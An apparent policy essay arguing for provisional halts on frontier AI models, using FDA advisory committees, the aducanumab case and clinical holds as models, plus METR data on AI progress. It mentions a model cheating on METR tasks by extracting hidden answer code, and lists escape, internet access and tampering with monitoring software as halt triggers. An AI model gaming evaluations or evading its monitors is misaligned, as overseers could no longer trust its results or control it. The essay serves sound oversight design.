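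The FDA's *advisory committees* took their present form under a 1972 law on the government's use of experts, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The agency chooses whether to convene a committee and usually doesn't. It does so mainly for important new types of medicine or for drugs that many patients want but that may not help them much. In limited cases, the agency must explain why it did not convene one, according to the health-care news site AJMC.

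Most of the voters are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, though some represent patients or consumers. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 meetings on drugs. The median committee had 15 members, and half of all members were temporary, appointed for a particular meeting.

The FDA also writes the questions its advisers vote on. Researcher Leah Rand explains in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* that advisers usually vote on whether the agency should approve a drug, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Neither question is purely technical, because the answer depends partly on how much harm an adviser is willing to accept.

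The agency's staff publish their own assessment before the committee meets. In June 2026 they pointed out shortcomings in the evidence for Moderna's flu vaccine (Alvarado, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, 2026). Two days later the committee unanimously backed the vaccine (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026).

At the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff present the evidence, and members of the public can speak. Rand's team studied 1,481 public statements from 161 meetings. Among speakers who had taken the drug or had a relative who had, 99 per cent urged approval. People who were disappointed with a drug seldom appeared.

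After the members vote, the FDA can follow the result, reject it or decide on other grounds. The agency in the Sanders–Casar bill could likewise reject its expert board's advice.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

A deciding body's *discordance rate* is the share of cases in which it departs from its advisers' recommendation. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted on drugs, devices and other medical products. The FDA's discordance rate was 22 per cent, or roughly 83 decisions. In three quarters of these, the FDA was stricter than its advisers, for example by not approving a product they had supported.

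Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with what the agency did afterwards. By November 2022 it had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88 per cent. When the FDA departed from the advice, it was usually more lenient than its advisers, whereas the earlier study had found it was usually stricter.

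The two studies disagree mostly because the researchers waited different lengths of time before counting. The table shows the votes on new drugs. The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.

| Committee's vote | FDA had acted in line with it after one year | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

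After one year the FDA had departed from 30 recommendations, and in 22 of those cases (73 per cent) it had not approved a drug that the committee supported. Zhang and colleagues, who also stopped counting after a year, found almost the same percentage. The FDA later approved most of those 22 drugs, as well as more of the drugs that committees had opposed.

*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) reports that the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter took the gap between 97 and 67 per cent as a sign that the FDA looks for reasons to approve drugs. The one-year figures give her less support. Many of the later approvals may have rested on new evidence, but the FDA seldom showed that evidence to the advisers who had voted no. It asked committees to vote again on only six drugs they had opposed. Each time, the committee reversed its vote and the FDA approved the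 drug.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that the advisers influenced the FDA, because they may only have guessed what it was going to do. Daval and colleagues add that the agency might arrange meetings to favour the answer it wants. Zhang and colleagues report that the FDA departed more often from close votes than from lopsided ones. Officials may hesitate to go against a united committee, or united committees may have had easier cases.

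In 2025 the FDA went against its advisers' vote in three of seven cases, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after votes against them, and rejected a third, SI-6603, after a vote in favour. That is 43 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to establish a change. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16 per cent, the chance of three or more such decisions in seven would still have been about 9 per cent.

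### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's best-known departure from its advisers' vote concerned aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024, *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*).

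Six months later Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. Study 301, which had the same design, showed no benefit. Across the two trials, 35 per cent of the patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020. FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) gave members a choice of yes, no or uncertain. The table shortens the questions and takes the vote counts from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020).

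| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small early trial support that evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the studies, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

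Members objected to the questions as well as the evidence. Oakes (2020) reports in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* that Michael Gold, the nonvoting industry representative, could not see how anyone could separate two trials of identical design. A similar question about Tamarack would have advisers consider the two replica networks it captured without regard for the six it did not.

The FDA and Biogen had also given the committee a joint briefing document, so some members found it hard to tell the regulator's opinion from the company's. The FDA's own statistician, Tristan Massie, saw no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, complained that the agency's presentation heavily favored Biogen's conclusions.

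The FDA was due to decide by 7 March 2021, but it asked Biogen for more information and postponed the decision until June. In the meantime, Emerson and two other advisers argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that there was no persuasive evidence for approval, according to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*.

On 7 June the FDA approved the drug on grounds the committee had not voted on. Under a procedure called *accelerated approval*, the agency can approve a drug for a serious disease if it changes a biological marker in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker here was amyloid. That day Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision in a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (2021). He acknowledged that the November meeting had not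 directly discussed this procedure. Biogen still had to show in another trial, within nine years, that patients benefited.

Three members of the committee resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who called the approval probably the worst drug decision in recent American history. The committee had lost a third of its permanent voting members, according to Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*.

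Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and few patients took it. Several large hospital systems declined to offer it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, said it would cover such drugs only for patients in certain studies.

In December 2022 staff of two committees of the House of Representatives published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation. It described an approval process "rife with irregularities" and criticised the FDA for dismissing its statisticians' unfavourable review, as Heidebrink and Paulson report. According to Common Dreams, FDA officials had written at least one paragraph of Biogen's submission.

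In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the trial will not show whether the drug helped patients. The company said the decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or effectiveness.

### What the vote achieved

The FDA approved aducanumab seven months after its advisers voted ten to none against it. Because the vote was public, anyone could see that the agency had departed from their advice. The agency had to explain itself on the day of the decision, and journalists and members of Congress knew what to ask about. The public meeting also revealed Massie's disagreement with his colleagues before the FDA decided.

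The vote's contribution to the drug's failure is harder to judge, because hospitals and Medicare could read the trial results themselves and might have refused the drug anyway. They could refuse it because a patient needs a doctor to prescribe a drug and usually an insurer to pay for it. Tamarack's maker could run the model on its own computers without anyone else's cooperation, so if the institute wrongly let it continue, there might be nobody left to object in time.

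Later evidence partly supported the FDA's reasoning about amyloid. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27 per cent in a large trial. But a third drug, gantenerumab, failed to help patients although it removed a similar amount of amyloid. Experts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether less amyloid predicts a benefit, and the FDA could have called the committee back in the spring of 2021 to vote on that question.

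A public vote is a weak check if the agency can base its decision on something the advisers didn't consider. Suppose the institute itself could halt Tamarack, and outside researchers voted 13 to 2 that the model was too dangerous to develop further. The institute might still let the work continue because the company had promised new security measures that the researchers had never examined. A law could prevent this by requiring the institute to consult the researchers again whenever the grounds for its decision changed.

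### The decline and return of the committees

The FDA can most easily avoid an unwelcome vote by not holding one. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of the agency's drug committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that committees considered 55 per cent of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 and 6 per cent of those it approved in 2021.

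In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency wanted to get away from meetings on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that they were redundant because the FDA had begun to publish its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the letters explain decisions the agency has already made, whereas meetings let people comment beforehand. Rejection letters also wouldn't have helped with aducanumab, because the FDA approved it.

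No advisory committee met to consider a drug application between July 2025 and the end of April 2026 (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*). The FDA held 14 committee meetings on all subjects in 2025, down from 38 the year before (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In March 2026, a senior official speaking on condition of anonymity held a press call to criticise an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. He told reporters that committees were costly and slow and that their members did not do their homework.

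Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025, preferred panels he picked himself. Zuckerman (2025) writes in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* that twelve experts chosen by Makary recommended that the FDA remove warnings from hormone treatments for menopause, and that officials announced in November 2025 that they would do so. Three years before he took office, Makary had attacked the FDA for approving COVID-19 boosters for children without consulting its committee. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that Daval and Kesselheim argue the FDA cannot stop convening committees on new drugs, because the law requires it to convene them at regular intervals.

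Makary resigned in May 2026. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more committee meetings, according to BioSpace. In July a committee considered two treatments that the agency had previously rejected. It voted against Capricor's cell therapy for a heart condition (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The next day it supported Replimune's melanoma drug despite the concerns of the FDA's scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

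On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members and called the committees a cornerstone of its work. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas has since resigned too and that Sara Brenner has replaced him. The FDA's leaders dropped the committees and revived them within a year, on their own authority, and Brenner or a later commissioner could drop them again.

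Officials can also keep the meetings but change who attends. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. The FDA's July panel on peptides was to include experts who promote them (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). Peptides are a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A law on AI testing could guard against both problems by letting scientific academies choose the advisers and by requiring the advisers to vote in public before the institute cleared certain kinds of model.

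### How much time a committee takes

The aducanumab meeting lasted about seven hours, but preparing for a meeting takes much longer. In July 2025 the FDA told Sydnexis, which has a treatment for short-sighted children, to prepare for a September meeting. The agency cancelled it in August, after the company had spent millions on preparations, according to Lawrence. Some companies have complained to the government about the cost, but several have publicly asked for meetings. A company that expects a rejection may prefer to argue its case in front of outsiders.

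A committee can prepare while the agency's staff continue their own review, so two months of preparation need not delay the decision by two months. The vote on Replimune's drug came three days before the FDA's deadline.

Daval and colleagues found that, for new drugs the FDA approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Neither figure measures the delay the committee caused, because the FDA would have needed some of the 74 days anyway, and companies may have spent much of the 700 gathering better evidence. Comparing these drugs with ones that never went to a committee would not isolate that delay either, because the FDA tends to send committees the hard cases. Aducanumab was approved 213 days after its vote, and the FDA's decision to postpone accounted for 92 of those days.

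If the institute convened advisers only after it finished testing Tamarack, two months of preparation would almost double the 69-day response. A standing committee that saw the results as they arrived could probably vote within a week of the last test. The institute could also stop the work first and hold the vote afterwards, as the FDA can suspend a drug trial without asking a committee.

### Whether the advisers should vote

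Robert Califf, who led the FDA under Presidents Obama and Biden, once suggested that committees might do better to discuss products without voting on them. A vote reduces a complicated opinion to one word, and the result depends on how the question is worded. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's wording varied substantially even when committees faced the same kind of decision. A no vote can also mean "not yet", as when advisers voted to delay two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until further trial results arrived. The FDA approved both without waiting.

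Most advisers want to keep the vote. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former advisers in 2024, and 87 per cent gave voting the highest score for importance. In a separate survey of more than 400 advisers, 95 per cent wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of products. But they were judging their own votes, so their support is weak evidence that voting improves the FDA's decisions.

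The better argument for having advisers vote is that a count is hard to misdescribe. If the aducanumab committee had only talked, the FDA could have said that opinions were mixed and pointed to the members who thought the drug affected the biology of the disease. It could not describe a vote of ten to none that way. After the mpox committee split in 2022, the WHO could say that Tedros had no advice to overrule, because the rules did not provide for a vote.

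Advisers can vote and still give their reasons, as the aducanumab committee did. Its "uncertain" option was less useful, because six of the 11 members chose it on the question about biology and the count does not show whether they thought an effect likely or unlikely. Advisers on Tamarack could each publish a probability, as the testers might, and then vote on whether the halt should continue. An adviser who put the chance of a disabled power grid at 3 per cent and voted for a halt would show that she thought that risk too high. The institute could then accept her estimate but openly disagree that the risk justified a halt.

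## Would a separate decision come in time?

While the minister considers the institute's report on Tamarack, the company can keep improving the model or start training its successor. By the time she decides, the company may already have a more capable system than the one the report describes. How much this matters depends on how long she takes and how fast AI improves.

### The arithmetic of delay

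Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every d months, and development continues while a decision is pending. After t months, the measure has grown by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

If the measure doubles every four months, it grows by 4 per cent in the seven days between the determination on Tamarack and the order to stop. It grows by 19 per cent in 30 days, which is how long an emergency order lasts under MIRI's draft treaty, and by a factor of 108 in 27 months, which is how long the IAEA's Board took to find Iran in non-compliance.

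We can replace the assumption with data on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest published doubling time, from METR's November update, is about 3.6 months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at each rate.

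| Delay | Doubling every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 30 days | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| 69 days (the whole response to Tamarack) | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.71 |
| 27 months | 18 | 108 | 181 | about 600 |

For a delay of a week or a month, the choice of rate makes little difference. In eight days, the length of the WHO's hesitation over COVID-19, the measure would grow by about 5 per cent. Over 27 months the estimates differ enormously, but all of them are bad. Even if the measure doubled only once a year, it would grow almost fivefold.

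A separate decision need not be too slow if the minister has a deadline. Most of the growth during the 69 days happens in the 60 days of testing, and a single body would have to test too. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to measure one model's time horizon.

### What a longer time horizon does not show

The formula describes the leading models as a group, whose ability rises in jumps as new models arrive. Once finished, Tamarack does not become 4 per cent more able while the minister reads.

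A doubled time horizon doesn't mean doubled danger either. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and a definite right answer. METR likens the times humans take on them to those of a new employee or a freelancer, who knows little about the project. A model's results also vary a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

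A model might need one particular skill, such as keeping itself running on stolen servers, before it could do serious harm. A 4 per cent improvement could give it that skill, while a hundredfold improvement at debugging might not. An escaped model could do its damage in an afternoon, which is a good reason to be able to stop a system quickly, and would be even if AI stopped improving.

The measure is also becoming less reliable for the most capable models. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any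 of these a robust measurement.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would take more than 16 months to improve that much. So a dispute about how to score one model can matter more than a year's delay in deciding what to do about it.

The doubling time is more reliable, because an error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor leaves it unchanged. But ErnestScribbler points out that it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because their faster times would make those tasks look too short.

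### AI systems that speed up AI research

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but AI companies increasingly use their models to build better ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer total hours than its researchers. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

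Success rates are a more informative measure of progress than hours of work, since an agent can spend all day on something useless. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

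These figures allow a rough check on METR's trend. In October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time must have more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with METR's trend but doesn't confirm a doubling time as short as 3.6 months. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents.

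METR's study of Anthropic, published in November, is more alarming. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had told investors only that it might cross that threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

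Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If progress accelerates, long delays become much worse. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Thirteen doublings would then fit into 27 months, and the measure would grow more than 8,000-fold, compared with 181-fold if the doubling time stayed constant. Over a 30-day delay, the measure would grow about as much in either case. No real process could speed up like this for ever, but nobody knows where it would stop.

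### The case that politics can keep up

The best argument for slower progress is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's measure suggests that by September the leading models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's workplace data, which is about 12 minutes. The workplace figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Benchmarks favour tasks that are tidier than real research and that a computer can mark.

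Bottlenecks may limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a third of the work of AI research requires human judgement and AI makes the rest instantaneous. Research would then go three times as fast, and better agents couldn't speed it up further until they took over some of the judgement. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and limited computing power may also slow them down. People at the company still decide which ideas to pursue. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

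But agents can be unreliable today and still improve quickly. The delay formula depends on how fast ability grows, and a 12-minute horizon could double as often as a 26-hour one. Naam's evidence of slow growth covers only a few months. He also discusses the objections that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied.

If Naam is right, a minister could probably take several weeks, and perhaps several months, to decide on Tamarack without much harm. It would still be reckless to start drafting a law after the institute had delivered its report. Legislators would have to pass the law beforehand and leave the minister a narrow choice and a deadline. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants mandatory safety rules and hopes that the companies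 will slow down voluntarily in the meantime.

### How the FDA stops a drug trial

A government that is unsure how much time it has can stop the work first and decide afterwards. The FDA routinely does this with drug trials. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must apply to the agency and wait 30 days. It may then begin unless the agency imposes a *clinical hold*, an order that postpones a planned trial or suspends one already under way. In a suspended trial, the company cannot give the drug to new patients, and patients already taking it generally must stop unless the FDA decides it is safer for them to continue.

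The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can order a hold by telephone. The division normally tries to settle the problem with the company first, but it can skip this step if patients face an immediate and serious risk.

The FDA can stop a trial without proving that the drug is harmful. It can do so if patients would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. It can also stop a later trial if the design is clearly too poor to answer the trial's question. The rule on missing information is especially useful because it prevents a company from keeping a trial going by withholding data that might stop it.

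The division director must send the company written reasons as soon as possible, and within 30 days. To get the hold lifted, the company must correct the problems and send a complete response, which the FDA must answer within 30 days. The trial stays suspended until the FDA allows it to resume, even if the FDA misses that deadline. The company can appeal within the agency.

Holds are fairly common. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, who worked at the FDA, reported in 2016 that the agency's drug centre had put about 9 per cent of one year's new applications on hold. The usual length of a hold is harder to determine because the FDA keeps applications confidential. Most holds become public only if the company announces them, so the well-known ones may not be typical.

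Pauses in clinical trials have lasted from a few days to most of a year. In October 2024 the FDA suspended Novavax's work on a flu vaccine and a combined flu and COVID-19 vaccine after a volunteer reported nerve damage. Doctors then diagnosed the volunteer with a disease that has no known link to vaccination, and the FDA lifted the hold about four weeks after Novavax announced it. AstraZeneca's American trial of its COVID-19 vaccine stopped for nearly seven weeks in 2020. In November 2019 the FDA put a hold on Solid Biosciences' trial of a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, and it lifted the hold almost 11 months later.

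A regulator can impose a hold quickly and still lift it too early. In July 2016 the FDA suspended a trial of a cancer treatment made by Juno Therapeutics after patients had died of brain swelling. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug that patients received alongside the treatment, and within a week the FDA let the trial resume without that drug, before anyone properly understood the cause of the swelling. That November two more patients developed fatal brain swelling, and Juno later abandoned the treatment.

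### What a provisional halt for AI would need

A provisional order would let the institute stop work on Tamarack in March and leave the minister to decide later whether to continue the stop. The order would need a low standard of evidence, because waiting for strong evidence would defeat its purpose.

The standard could be low under the earlier formula for weighing errors. The tester who put the cost of a false alarm and a missed alarm at £50 billion each wanted a probability above 50 per cent before she would support a halt. If a 30-day stop costs only £500 million and would avert the £50 billion loss, she should support it at any probability above about 1 per cent. If she expects the minister to let a dangerous model continue half the time anyway, the stop is worth half as much, and her threshold rises to about 2 per cent.

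Nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance, so the law should name events that justify a stop. These might include a model taking over a replica power network, reaching the internet without permission, or tampering with the software that monitors it. Refusing testers access should also count, just as withholding information is grounds for stopping a drug trial. The EU's scientific panel can already send an alert on suspicion, but the alert doesn't stop anything. Testers would also need to hear about such events promptly. In drug trials, companies have seven days to tell the FDA about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused.

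The order should expire on a fixed date, unlike a clinical hold. The FDA's power over suspect food is a better model. Officials who have reason to believe that food is contaminated can detain it for 20 days, or 30 if they need more time to go to court.

The term has to fit the length of the tests. If the institute stopped work on Tamarack on 4 March, a 30-day order would expire on 3 April, a month before the tests were complete. One renewal would extend it to 3 May, the day after the determination but six days before the minister decided. The law could allow a first term of 30 days and, with the minister's written approval, a second of 45. She would then have until 18 May to confirm the halt or end it.

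The order must also cover enough of the company's work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the training it analysed, OpenAI found that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent over the following week, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. Although those restrictions were not a halt, a company ordered to stop work on Tamarack could likewise move its chips to Tamarack's successor. An order covering every model of similar size would prevent this, but would do much more harm if the alarm was false.

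Provisional orders give the testers some of the power that supporters of separate bodies wanted to deny them. Tamarack's maker could still accuse the institute of enjoying its authority. But the institute could not close the company or keep the model shut down for long, and it could justify a stop by showing that one of the listed events had occurred, without calling Tamarack a superintelligence.

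### False alarms, inertia and finished models

With a threshold of 1 per cent, as many as 99 in every 100 stops could prove unnecessary, and people may no longer take them seriously. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Ministers might start cancelling the institute's orders without reading the evidence, and companies might lobby to abolish its power to issue them.

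However, a company has to obey an order to stop even if it doubts the danger, while people can ignore a tornado warning. The FDA still uses holds despite many false alarms, perhaps because companies expect them and the agency has to explain each one. The institute could publish what each stop cost and what later tests found. If most stops on one of the listed grounds proved pointless, legislators could remove that ground.

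A temporary stop can also last much longer than intended. In October 2014 the US government suspended funding for certain experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while it worked out a policy. It did not lift the suspension until December 2017. A minister could find it convenient to keep renewing a halt on Tamarack, since she would never have to defend a permanent ban or take the blame for a disaster.

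An expiry date and a limit on renewals would press the minister to decide, but if she did nothing, work on a dangerous model would resume. A company might also stall until the order ran out. The law could pause the countdown whenever the company owed the testers information, much as the FDA's 30 days begin only when it has a complete response. Whether the halt should then end if the minister hasn't decided depends on which mistake legislators fear more. If they think letting work resume on a dangerous model is far worse than holding up a safe one, they could keep the halt in place until she signed a release, and let the company ask a court to order her to decide.

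Timing is harder to fix. A drug does nothing while it is on hold, but once Tamarack has finished training, its maker can run it for staff, copy it to another country or lose it to thieves. An order that stopped only further training would leave all of this possible, so it would also have to restrict who could run the model and require the company to store every copy securely. The model would still exist, and the minister would face the same pressure to release it when the order ended. An order issued during training would leave behind a less capable model. This is one advantage of the early pauses in MIRI's treaty and of OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026.

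Legislators could avoid some of these problems by scheduling stops in advance. The FDA's 30-day wait comes before anyone takes the drug. An AI law could similarly divide a large training run into stages. After each stage, the company would have to stop until the testers had examined the partly trained model and someone had approved the next stage. If the minister then took three months to decide about Tamarack, the company would lose three months and a foreign rival might overtake it, but Tamarack would not become more capable during the delay.
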